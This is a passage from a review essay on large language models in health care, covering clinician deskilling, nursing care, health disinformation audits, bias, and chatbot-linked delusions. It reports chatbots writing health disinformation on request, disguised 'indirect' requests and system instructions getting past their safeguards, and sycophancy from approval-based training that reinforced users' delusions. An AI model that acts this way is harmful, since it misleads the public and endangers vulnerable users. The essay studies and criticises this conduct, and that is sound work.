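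The centres introduced the software at the end of 2021. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers looked back at the three months before and after, and that examinations in the later period were randomly assigned to use AI or not. Doctors therefore could not reserve the software for difficult patients. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, the comparison covered 795 unaided examinations from before the introduction and 648 from after, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

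The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network reports a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this six-point drop, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. In an analysis that also included the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the doctors started using AI.

Apart from chance, the rate could also have fallen because patients that winter differed in some way that age and sex do not capture, or because the doctors were busier. All four centres adopted the software at about the same time, and the study had no comparison group of centres without it, so it can't rule out these explanations. The random allocation doesn't help, because it applied only to the later period.

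The change was also oddly fast for a loss of skill. Someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies is unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. It seems more likely that the doctors searched less carefully because they had become used to software that marked suspicious spots for them. Marcin Romańczyk, who found the result surprising, told Fortune (2025) that he suspected over-reliance. The researchers' explanation, quoted by Scientific American, is that clinicians may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without AI. If that is right, the doctors had lost a habit of attention more than an ability. The distinction doesn't help a patient whose adenoma was missed, but a reminder or a change of routine might restore attention, while a lost ability needs practice.

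Yuichi Mori, another of the researchers, told Scientific American that the phenomenon needs confirmation and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Caution is even more appropriate for LLMs, because the task is different. Spotting a polyp on a moving image takes a fraction of a second, whereas a doctor who consults an LLM about a diagnosis reads an explanation, and might learn from it or stop working out explanations unaided. The colonoscopy result makes the second outcome more plausible but does not show how likely it is.

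The recent trials of LLMs and clinical reasoning, including the experiments in Lahore and Kenya, tested how an LLM's advice, good or bad, affects clinicians while they have it in front of them. To measure deskilling, which these trials did not do, researchers would have to let clinicians use an LLM for some months, take it away, and compare them with colleagues who never had it.

Loss of skill is even harder to study in students, because they have no earlier level of skill for comparison. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta-synthesis of nursing students' experiences with generative artificial intelligence-assisted learning*, combined 18 interview-based and similar studies with 436 participants in total. Students valued the speed of generative AI and its help with difficult concepts, but many worried about its effects on them. Canadian undergraduates in one of the studies spoke of a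 risk of losing basic skills and competencies. However, some students in *Nursing Students' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* asked for wider use of AI in teaching and for a specialised AI system for nursing.

These studies show that the editorial writers' fear is common among the people they were worried about, but not that it has come true. A student's opinion that ChatGPT has weakened their critical thinking still has to be tested. In 2023, Choi and colleagues asked for research on ChatGPT's effect on critical thinking and clinical reasoning, and interviews provide only a small part of that research.

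### Whether the lost skill still matters

Even a real loss of skill may not harm patients if the machine works well and is always available. If we take the colonoscopy figures at face value and assume that doctors using AI find adenomas in 34% of examinations (an invented number), then using AI in nine examinations out of ten gives an overall rate of 32.8%. That is well above the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, even though the rate in examinations without AI has fallen to 22.4%. If only half of examinations use AI, the overall rate is 28.2%, and the gain has disappeared.

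The same reasoning applies to LLMs, but an LLM is rarely supposed to work alone. Hospitals and regulators rely on clinicians to check its output, so clinicians still need the skill while the tool is running. If deskilling makes them worse at noticing a wrong dose, it weakens the safeguard when people most depend on it. This is the best reason to accept the third premise, but it assumes that the human check works. Some of the diagnostic comparisons suggest that the check already does little good, and anyone who accepts this has less reason to worry about its decline.

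Some skills also support others. A paediatric nurse in Wang and colleagues' review used AI to outline a bulletin board on infant health, then filled it in from professional knowledge. The nurse probably lost no skill that matters to infant care by doing this. But writing a handover at the end of a shift makes a nurse go back over each patient, and the nurse sometimes notices something in the process. An experienced nurse commenting on AI handovers worried that younger colleagues "might start trusting the machine too much", and added that nursing is about "connecting things that don't obviously connect". An AI draft could remove this review or leave more time for it, depending on how the nurse uses the draft.

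Schools and hospitals would do better to ask which tasks they would be content for people to forget than whether AI deskills nurses in general. Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues (2026) list deskilling among their concerns in *NAIL-G*, a framework for teaching and governing AI in nursing. They argue that teaching individuals to use AI well is not enough, because harm can arise from how a tool fits with tasks, staffing and the organisation. They want institutions to disclose AI use, report incidents and audit the results. The framework is a synthesis of 14 existing documents, and nobody has yet shown that following it preserves skill.

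### Whether a chatbot's reply can count as care

In April 2023 a widely reported study seemed to contradict the nursing argument. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* used 195 questions that people had asked on Reddit and a verified physician had answered. Ayers and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT and had health professionals rate both answers without knowing which was which. The raters preferred the chatbot's answer in 79% of evaluations and judged 45% of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'.

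There are strong objections to reading much into this. The physicians were volunteers replying to strangers in their spare time. Their replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's averaged 211, and longer answers have more room for kind phrases. The raters were clinicians who had co-authored the study, not the people who had asked the questions, and they did not check whether the answers were accurate. A terse forum reply is also weak evidence of how the same doctor behaves with a frightened patient in the room. The study is now out of date as a measure of any model, but it showed that a machine could produce text that readers recognise as empathetic, which several editorials of the time had implied it could not do.

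The better reply from nursing is that the profession means more by empathy than empathetic wording. Guersenzvaig and Delgado (2025) made that point in the title of their editorial on "empathic" chatbots, *Empathy is More Than Just a Word*. On this view, care requires someone who understands that another person is suffering and responds because of it. A language model has no such concern for the patient, so even a comforting reply from it is not care.

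The nursing view is weakest in requiring that care involve feeling. At the end of a twelve-hour shift, a nurse may say the right thing to a grieving relative while feeling only tiredness, and few people would deny that the relative received care. If sincere emotion were essential, much professional nursing would not count as care. Defenders of the nursing view can answer that the tired nurse can still do things the chatbot cannot, such as notice that the relative is about to faint, fetch a chair, call the doctor and come back in an hour. The nurse can also be blamed for not coming back. This argument is stronger because it rests on what nurses notice and are answerable for, not on what they feel. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes the related point that, on one view, trust only makes sense towards someone who could betray us.

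Interviews with nurses suggest that being with a patient is partly a way of finding things out. Intensive care nurses in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, a study from October 2026, spoke of empathy and touch, but one also described reading a patient's face, colour and behaviour on entering the room. In *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, a nurse mentioned both "nurses' eyes in observing a patient's condition" and the warmth of holding a patient's hand. If a hospital uses a chatbot in place of a conversation with a nurse, it may miss that the patient is paler than yesterday. That would matter even to someone who thinks talk of human warmth is sentimental.

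A chatbot's reply can still be useful to someone who is awake at three in the morning with a worrying test result and has no nurse to talk to, because a patient, kind explanation is better than none. But a reply people like may not improve their health. Woodnutt and colleagues cite a trial in which women with low mood around childbirth liked talking to an older chatbot, but their mood did not improve overall.

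### What nurses report, and where the saved time goes

By November 2026, Wang and colleagues had reviewed 13 interview studies covering 234 registered nurses in six countries. In all 13, nurses used generative AI for practical tasks such as documentation, handover summaries and patient leaflets, or to keep up with research. In 11, nurses also feared "professional erosion", the reviewers' term for weaker critical thinking, less human contact and uncertainty about what a nurse is for. Nurses in 12 studies were concerned about inaccuracy, privacy and unreliable systems, and nurses in six were concerned about who would be legally responsible for an error.

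The editorials of 2023 therefore anticipated fairly well what nurses would worry about. It is less clear how far nurses' experience confirms those worries. The review counts studies rather than nurses, so a fear that one participant in each study expressed would look as common as one that every participant shared. Nurses also have an interest in believing that a machine cannot do their job. The reviewers, by contrast, were clinical nurses who used generative AI every day and liked it, and they acknowledge that this may have led them to play down bad experiences.

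The nurses disagreed most about whether the technology would give them more time with patients. Some hoped that less paperwork would let them return to the bedside, while others expected dependence on the technology to keep them from it. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which AI drafting cut the time spent on paperwork by about 40%. Topaz (2026) estimates that it saves roughly 25% to 50% of charting time, but warns in a commentary on nurse–patient relationships that employers may build the saved time into productivity targets, so that a nurse who finishes notes 40 minutes sooner may be given another patient.

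On this account, an LLM could reduce human care without talking to a patient, and improving the model would not prevent this. An American nurse administrator in Wang and colleagues' review looked forward to avatars that would take over some of the "time-intensive and repetitive conversations that nurses have". The World Health Organization estimated a worldwide shortage of 5.8 million nurses and midwives in 2023, so sometimes the alternative to an avatar will be no conversation at all. Where a nurse is available, the choice belongs to whoever sets staffing levels, and Topaz addresses the warning to policymakers, health system leaders and nursing executives, not to the nurses using the software.

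## Misinformation, bias and unequal benefit across populations

Some of the harms that public health journals warned of can be seen only across a population. If false claims about the measles vaccine lower uptake by two percentage points, more children will catch measles, but no doctor can tell which of them would otherwise have been vaccinated. Clinicians cannot prevent this kind of harm by checking one answer at a time, so public health writers looked more often to technology companies, regulators and international bodies to prevent it.

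### The AI-driven infodemic

The word "infodemic" is older than ChatGPT. *Infodemic* (Simon and Camargo, 2024) traces it to the political analyst David Rothkopf, who used it in 2003, during the SARS outbreak, to describe a mixture of a few facts with fear, speculation and rumour, spread around the world by modern technology. In February 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the word to describe an over-abundance of information, some of it accurate, that made reliable guidance hard to find. Google Scholar listed 54 entries containing the word up to the end of 2019, and more than 23,000 between then and 2023.

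Rothkopf and WHO worried mainly about how much information there was and how it spread. In *ChatGPT and the rise of large language models*, De Angelis, Baglivo and colleagues (2023) also worried about how people produce it. They expected LLMs to produce so much human-sounding text that any future infodemic would be an "AI-driven infodemic". They attributed this to models that submissively follow instructions, used by people who mean to deceive or who don't know the subject. In their account, the text reaches the public through social media, where people can aim it at particular groups, and through predatory journals, which accept articles without proper checks. It harms people by leading them to make worse decisions about their health, as some did when they took hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19.

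De Angelis and colleagues proposed a "detectable-by-design" policy, under which a company could release a new model only if others could reliably identify its output as machine-made. They admitted that companies might resist this because it would slow development. They also wanted WHO and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control to set up expert groups to monitor the misuse of LLMs.

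Simon and Camargo think the epidemic metaphor is misleading. An epidemic has one traceable cause, whereas information comes from many sources with many motives. People also choose what to read and believe, and during the COVID-19 pandemic many of them turned to established news outlets and health experts. The first objection is weaker when the metaphor is applied to AI, because a small number of companies make the most widely used models and a regulator can find them. The second still applies, since a false article does no harm if nobody reads or believes it, however easy it was to write.

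The detectable-by-design policy has a weakness too, because text may influence readers even when they know AI wrote it. *Generative AI and health misinformation* (2026) cites studies in which labelling material as AI-generated did not reliably make people think it less accurate or share it less. In two experiments with 1,223 people, reported in *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* (2025), a misleading AI-written article influenced readers' reasoning regardless of whether they thought a person or a machine had written it. A general disclaimer did not help, but correcting the article's content did. Detection could still help a journal or a social media company remove text, but it would do less for a reader who has already seen it.

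### Whether chatbots would write disinformation on request

Misinformation is any false or misleading information, while disinformation is false information that someone creates or spreads to deceive. Three leading medical journals each published an audit of whether LLMs would produce health disinformation. Overlapping teams centred on Flinders University in Adelaide carried out all three audits, so the audits do not independently confirm one another.

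*Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (2024), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, describes how health professionals and researchers used one public model to produce 102 articles of disinformation about vaccines and vaping in 65 minutes. The articles addressed groups such as pregnant women and young parents, and included invented testimonials from patients and clinicians. They also used other AI tools to make 20 realistic accompanying images in under two minutes.

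In September 2023, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer (*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, *The BMJ*, 2024). Three of the chatbots wrote 113 of the 120 posts requested. Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude refused every time, even though Copilot ran on GPT-4, the same model as ChatGPT, which never refused. Twelve weeks later, Copilot was writing the posts too. The team reported the problem to the developers and sent a reminder, but got no reply. They concluded that companies as valuable as OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had the ability and an obligation to do better.

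*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question in November 2025 with newer models and six topics. The table compares the number of requests that produced disinformation then and in September 2023. "Indirect" requests were worded to disguise their purpose.

| Chatbot | 2023, direct | 2025, direct | 2025, indirect |
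|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| ChatGPT | 40 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Google's Bard, later Gemini | 37 of 40 | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Meta's Llama models | 36 of 40 | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |
| Grok | not tested | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |

ChatGPT's safeguards had improved greatly and Copilot's had got worse, although Copilot was again running on an OpenAI model. Safeguards therefore depend on what each company chooses to build and maintain, and they do not automatically improve when models do. All six companies could presumably have built safeguards as strong as those of Claude and ChatGPT, which supports the decision to hold developers responsible. The audit covered only English text on six well-known falsehoods, and the companies have since released newer models.

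A language model that refuses a request from a member of the public may still follow instructions from a business that builds a product on it. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, an audit in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) set up five models as health chatbots and instructed them to answer wrongly in a scientific tone. Of 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. Four models gave disinformation every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of its 20 answers. A person who consults such a chatbot would have no sign that anyone had tampered with it.

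These audits measure whether a model will produce falsehoods on request, but some writers confuse this with how often it misleads people who want the truth. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (2026) found that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek produced nearly all the medical disinformation requested. It warned that, with such weak safeguards, the models might mislead clinicians in the many Chinese hospitals that use DeepSeek. That warning needs different evidence, because doctors do not ask their hospital's software to invent disinformation.

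*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Omar and colleagues, who put 3.4 million prompts to 20 LLMs. The models could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones when the claims were written in familiar clinical language, such as that of a hospital discharge note. Users could pass on an error in a patient's record this way without intending to deceive anyone.

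### From cheaper text to belief and harm

The main argument against the AI-driven infodemic came from outside the health journals. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), the communication researchers Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, and most of it is consumed by a small group of very active users, who often distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views. More supply would change little, because their demand is easy to meet and people have limited time to read. Better quality would not matter much either, because most people mainly see mainstream sources. To tip the balance toward misinformation, AI would have to raise its appeal 20 to 100 times more than it raised the appeal of reliable content.

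The argument is convincing for rich democracies in ordinary times, which is where most of its evidence comes from, as Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge. It is weaker for a new disease, because in the first weeks of an outbreak people urgently want answers that scientists do not yet have. WHO's *Infodemic* describes such gaps as "information voids". The argument also depends on misinformation having to compete for attention, but a chatbot's answer already has the attention of the person who asked the question.

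LLMs can persuade people in conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked American participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an LLM, which argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version, with its safeguards in place, had much the same effects.

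Other results were more reassuring. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had before the first. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracies by about two thirds, and the newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. The participants discussed many kinds of conspiracy theories, not specifically medical ones, and agreed to a conversation they might never have started outside the study. The results therefore show that a chatbot can mislead people who are willing to talk with it, but not how many people would encounter such a chatbot.

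The same persuasiveness can also help public health. In an experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that fact-based conversations lowered confidence in conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) reports a lasting benefit from videos. The health workers who helped that project identify false beliefs had met patients who thought vaccines cause infertility or early death.

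Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found few studies linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm. They separate the production of false content from its spread, its credibility, its effect on behaviour and the clinical harm it causes. Evidence for one stage does not establish the next. They cite a randomised study in which online misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, but the study did not test AI-generated material.

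Evidence of such harm is lacking partly because the harm would be hard to detect. A small fall in vaccination has many possible causes, including human-made rumours, inconvenient clinics and distrust left over from the pandemic. The lack of evidence is therefore only weakly reassuring, but it is also a reason not to measure harm by the number of generated blog posts. De Angelis and colleagues were right that LLMs would make health disinformation easy to produce, but their prediction that this would dramatically worsen every future infodemic remains untested.

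### Race, income and the typical patient

An LLM can learn bias from medical literature. For years, laboratories in the United States used a formula that estimated better kidney function for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same blood test result. This could make kidney disease look milder than it was and delay referral for a transplant. Specialists dropped the adjustment in 2021, but models still train on the older textbooks and articles that include it.

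In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked four chatbots nine questions, five times each, on topics such as kidney function, lung capacity and skin thickness. All four sometimes repeated discredited claims about racial differences, and their answers to the same question varied. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care* (2024), Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent typical patients with various diseases. GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups in how common the diseases are. Changing only a patient's race or gender in a written case also changed some of its diagnoses and recommendations. Companies have long since replaced the models tested in both studies.

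A larger study from 2025 suggests that the problem persisted in later models. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each in many versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, though some of those extra scans may have been unnecessary. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six or seven times as often as doctors thought appropriate.

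In their 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of a patient's race or gender on how urgently the tool advised seeking care, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out differences that would matter to patients. The two studies also measured different things. A model could send patients of every race and gender to hospital with equal urgency and still recommend different tests for them once they arrived.

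An individual clinician is badly placed to prevent this harm. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 30% of richer patients and 27% of poorer patients with the same symptoms. A doctor who sees twenty such patients a month will not notice the gap, and each recommendation may look reasonable. Across 100,000 poorer patients, that gap means 3,000 fewer scans. Detecting it takes someone who can compare thousands of cases, or rerun the same case with only the patient's income changed, which usually means the developer, a large hospital system or a regulator with the power to demand the data.

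Human doctors are biased too, and doctors devised the kidney formula. A developer can correct a model for all its users in one update, while no training course can correct all doctors at once. But an error that the developer misses also reaches all of those users at once.

Correcting bias also involves non-technical choices. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, imagine two ways of reducing bias in a model. They suggest that the method that leaves slightly more bias might be preferable if the remaining bias made the outcome more equitable, for instance by favouring a group that already has worse health. Critics could reply that patients with identical symptoms should get identical advice. Knowing how discrimination damages health helps to weigh these positions, but a company should not settle the matter privately for millions of patients.

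### Poorer countries and the "Greek gift"

*The Lancet Regional Health*, a group of regional journals, published an exchange about ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries. In *ChatGPT: promise and challenges for deployment in low- and middle-income countries* (2023), Wang, Sanders and colleagues described how it might teach people about health, help sort urgent cases from minor ones, work in several languages and train staff where patients struggle to get care. They also discussed its limitations. Another contribution had the phrase "A Greek gift?" in its title, an allusion to the Trojan horse.

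The comparison fits the risk of dependence. A clinic that builds its routines around a cheap foreign product has little power if the company raises the price, withdraws the product or changes how it behaves. Copilot's safeguards, for instance, disappeared within twelve weeks without a public explanation. A ministry of health could reduce the risk by negotiating long contracts or by running models on its own computers, though running its own models would require staff to maintain them.

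Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, expects for-profit companies to bring useful health technology to rich countries first. People in poorer countries, and minorities everywhere, would face systems built on data that represent them badly. *Scarcity of research on psychological or psychiatric states using validated questionnaires* (2023) reported early signs of this. When asked to interpret data on psychological research around the world, ChatGPT 3.5 concentrated on high-income countries, described the others inadequately and put some countries in the wrong income group. Language may add to the gap. Modi and colleagues cite evaluations in which chatbots' health answers were less accurate in languages other than English.

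The opposing argument is that a mediocre tool may do the most good where people have the fewest alternatives. Sound advice on dehydration helps a mother more if she lives a day's journey from a doctor than if she lives beside a hospital. This argument is plausible but has modest support, since the Kenyan trial of AI Consult did not establish that patients got healthier.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as unfair. If chatbots raised the share of people who treat a child's fever correctly from 60% to 80% in a rich country and from 30% to 40% in a poor one, the gap between the countries would grow from 30 to 40 percentage points, even though children in both would be better off. Someone who wants to close gaps, as Faerron Guzmán does, would find this disappointing, but someone who cares most about how the worst-off fare would still want the chatbots. Both would object if a government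 used chatbots as a reason to stop training nurses, because children in the poor country might then lose more than they had gained.

Faerron Guzmán wants global health professionals involved in AI systems from the design stage onwards, and calls for a global treaty that holds both governments and companies to account. It would resemble the pandemic accord that countries were negotiating at the time, and global health professionals could draw on their experience of earlier treaties, such as WHO's on tobacco control. The AI treaty would also cover autonomous weapons and AI that escapes human control. It would help poorer countries only if the countries where the companies are based joined.

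### AI as a determinant of health

Income, housing, schooling and discrimination are social determinants of health, conditions that make people healthy or ill before they see a doctor. Wagner, Doerr and Schmit classify AI as a structural determinant, something that shapes those conditions and who gets the better ones. An algorithm used to approve bank loans affects who owns a home, and one that selects posts to hold users' attention may affect the mental health of teenage girls.

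Wagner and colleagues describe how AI systems that may have nothing to do with medicine can harm the health of whole groups through loans, jobs, news and public policy. This threat differs greatly from that of wrong medical answers, and the people affected often don't know that an algorithm was involved. Doctors can treat the resulting illness but cannot prevent it, so Wagner and colleagues call on governments and standard-setting bodies to act and to include public health experts. They cite a review of 638 voluntary AI frameworks that identified 78 themes, of which five concerned health and none focused on public health.

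The account is so broad that it may explain too little. Most of its examples involve older kinds of AI, and almost any large industry affects income or housing. The account is most useful when it identifies a particular decision that someone could change, such as a lender's choice of algorithm.

*ChatGPT sits the DFPH exam* (2024) uses a narrower term for AI, "commercial determinant of health", meaning private business activity that significantly affects health. The term highlights a possible conflict between profit and public health. Tobacco is the usual example, but LLMs have legitimate medical uses, so medicines, which help most patients and harm some, are a closer comparison. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* audit proposed borrowing the emphasis on transparency, surveillance and regulation from pharmacovigilance, the system for monitoring drugs after they go on sale.

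Writers who thought governments should act disagreed about how. Wagner and colleagues borrow the idea of harm reduction, which means choosing a workable improvement over an ideal that may never be achieved. They argue that technology changes faster than legislation, so governments should begin with "soft law", standards that are often voluntary and quick to revise. Regulators could later reward companies that comply, much as American regulators rely on a private body's standards to oversee hospitals.

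The disinformation audits give reason to doubt that voluntary standards would be enough. Several of the world's richest companies did not answer researchers who reported a fault, and some still had weak safeguards two years later. A law could require companies to publish the results of regular outside tests and to answer reports of harm. Wagner and colleagues are right that the speed of change makes detailed technical rules impractical, but these two duties would not become obsolete when a company released a new model.

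## Emotional dependence, delusion and self-harm

During 2025, psychiatric journals began discussing harm from the relationship a person forms with a chatbot over weeks or months, rather than from false statements such as wrong doses, invented references and vaccine rumours. Articles on this harm often treat dependence, reinforced delusions and missed suicidal intent as one problem, although these need different remedies.

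A student who talks to a chatbot every evening and stops ringing her friends may be becoming dependent on it, even if every reply is kind and accurate. A man who suspects that his colleagues are sending him coded messages may be developing a delusion, a false belief that resists evidence, and a chatbot that helps him decode them reinforces it. Someone who asks for help with farewell letters and a new home for the dog may be planning suicide, and a chatbot that simply drafts the letters has missed the warning signs. A daily time limit might help the student, but the letter writer may need only one conversation to get the letters written and might be better helped by a crisis hotline number, which would do little for the student.

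### Østergaard's question

In August 2023, *Schizophrenia Bulletin* published *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?*, an editorial by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality in which a person usually has delusions or hallucinations. According to Dolan's summary in *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), Østergaard thought people would feel a mental conflict when they talked to something that seemed alive but that they knew was a machine. He thought this conflict might trigger psychosis in people predisposed to it, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas.

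The editorial's examples were imaginary, and there were no verified cases at the time. In one example, a patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. In another, a patient had devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet. The editorial urged clinicians to get to know the technology so that they could recognise such symptoms.

Østergaard's *Chatbots and delusions* (2025) describes his original concern as "merely based on speculation", and Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him calling it a gut feeling that came from trying ChatGPT himself. By 2025 his explanation had also shifted, and he put most of the blame on the chatbots' sycophancy and much less on the strangeness of talking to a machine.

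### How training on approval rewards agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains a model after pre-training. Developers first show the model examples of good answers. They then give it a prompt and score each of its responses with reward signals, which measure things like whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. They adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeat the process with more prompts.

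Training a model on user ratings can make it flatter people even if nobody instructs it to. Suppose a user writes that a neighbour's porch light is flashing messages. One reply suggests a faulty sensor and asks how the user has been sleeping. Another praises the user's powers of observation and proposes keeping a log of the flashes. If users give the second kind of reply a thumbs-up more often, and those ratings count towards the training score, training will make such replies more common for everyone.

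Sycophantic chatbots do little harm to most people, who might receive undeserved praise for a poem. They do more harm to someone with an emerging delusion, who takes the agreement as evidence. A sceptical friend would look doubtful or ring a relative, but a sycophantic chatbot agrees, then also supports the slightly stranger idea the user brings next.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly logical person. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that he has made a great discovery. He believes the chatbot would agree with him 90% of the time if he were right and 5% of the time if he were wrong, so he multiplies his odds by 18 each time it agrees, treating each agreement as independent. One agreement raises his confidence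 to about 15%, two to 77% and three to 98%. His arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot would have agreed whether or not he was right, so its agreement was not evidence of a discovery.

The paper considers forcing chatbots to be truthful as one remedy. This would not be enough, because a chatbot can mislead by mentioning only the true facts that favour the user's theory. Better fact-checking would reduce hallucination, but it would not prevent this selective use of facts.

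By 25 April 2025, OpenAI had released an update to all users of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

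The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision. It had used users' approval both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked.

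The withdrawal is strong evidence that approval can make a model more sycophantic and that ordinary testing can miss the change, since OpenAI had good reason to play both down. It is weak evidence about psychosis, because the update was available for only a few days and can explain few of the cases that psychiatrists later described. The version that OpenAI restored also had the problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied 19 people whose conversations had led them into delusional thinking, and most of the chats it examined were with GPT-4o.

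### From guesswork to "AI psychosis"

Østergaard returned to the subject in August 2025 with an editorial subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". According to Dolan, users, relatives and journalists had been writing to him about episodes that resembled the ones he had imagined. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial had risen from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, though this is better evidence of public interest than of illness.

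In one widely reported case, Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a simulation. It reportedly encouraged him to stop his medication and told him he could fly if he believed it completely. He spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it before he realised something was wrong.

In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard extended the hypothesis to mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He suggested that chatbots might worsen it by boosting elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, encouraging hypersexuality and keeping people awake. To illustrate this, he opened a ChatGPT account and pretended to be mildly manic. ChatGPT praised his energy, helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress, and drafted a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. Østergaard admitted that he set out to prove a point and may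 have prompted the chatbot to respond this way. The conversation shows that ChatGPT could behave like this, but a real patient's conversation might have gone differently.

By February 2026 the tone was more confident. In *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) declared that the phenomenon was "no longer just a hypothesis". Yet their evidence was mainly media reports and people's own accounts, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how common the problem was. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on written scenarios. Psychiatrists were publishing opinion ahead of data, as medical editors had in early 2023, though this time real patients had prompted them.

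No diagnostic manual recognises the phrase "AI psychosis", and it can mislead. Hudon and Stip, in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (2025), use it only as a descriptive label and make no causal claim, but a reader who sees it in a headline will naturally assume that AI causes the psychosis. "Psychosis" may also be too broad. The common themes that Kumari and Otermans list are all delusions, involving grandeur, divine contact, romance and persecution. Psychosis can also involve hearing voices or disordered speech, which they hardly mention.

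The phrase "AI psychosis" also covers patients whose illness involves AI in different ways. People have long built delusions around new technology, and a man who thinks an AI is controlling his thoughts may never have used a chatbot. In a typology from *The Lancet Digital Health*, a chatbot may be a catalyst that brings on symptoms in a healthy person, an amplifier that validates distorted ideas the person already has, a co-author that helps develop a harmful story, or merely the object of a delusion. Only the catalyst fits what most people would understand by the phrase.

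### Whether chatbots cause the illness

*Sycophantic Chatbots* cites almost 300 cases collected by the Human Line Project, and press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 700 million users ChatGPT had in July 2025. If one adult in 5,000 developed psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would include 140,000 of those users. Many would talk to ChatGPT while becoming ill, so journalists could find hundreds of alarming conversations even if chatbots did no harm.

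Illness can also cause heavy use. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps little and wants to talk, and a chatbot will reply all night. The sleeplessness that Østergaard lists as a possible effect of chatbots may therefore have come before the heavy use. The same patient's illness could lead to longer conversations that then make it worse.

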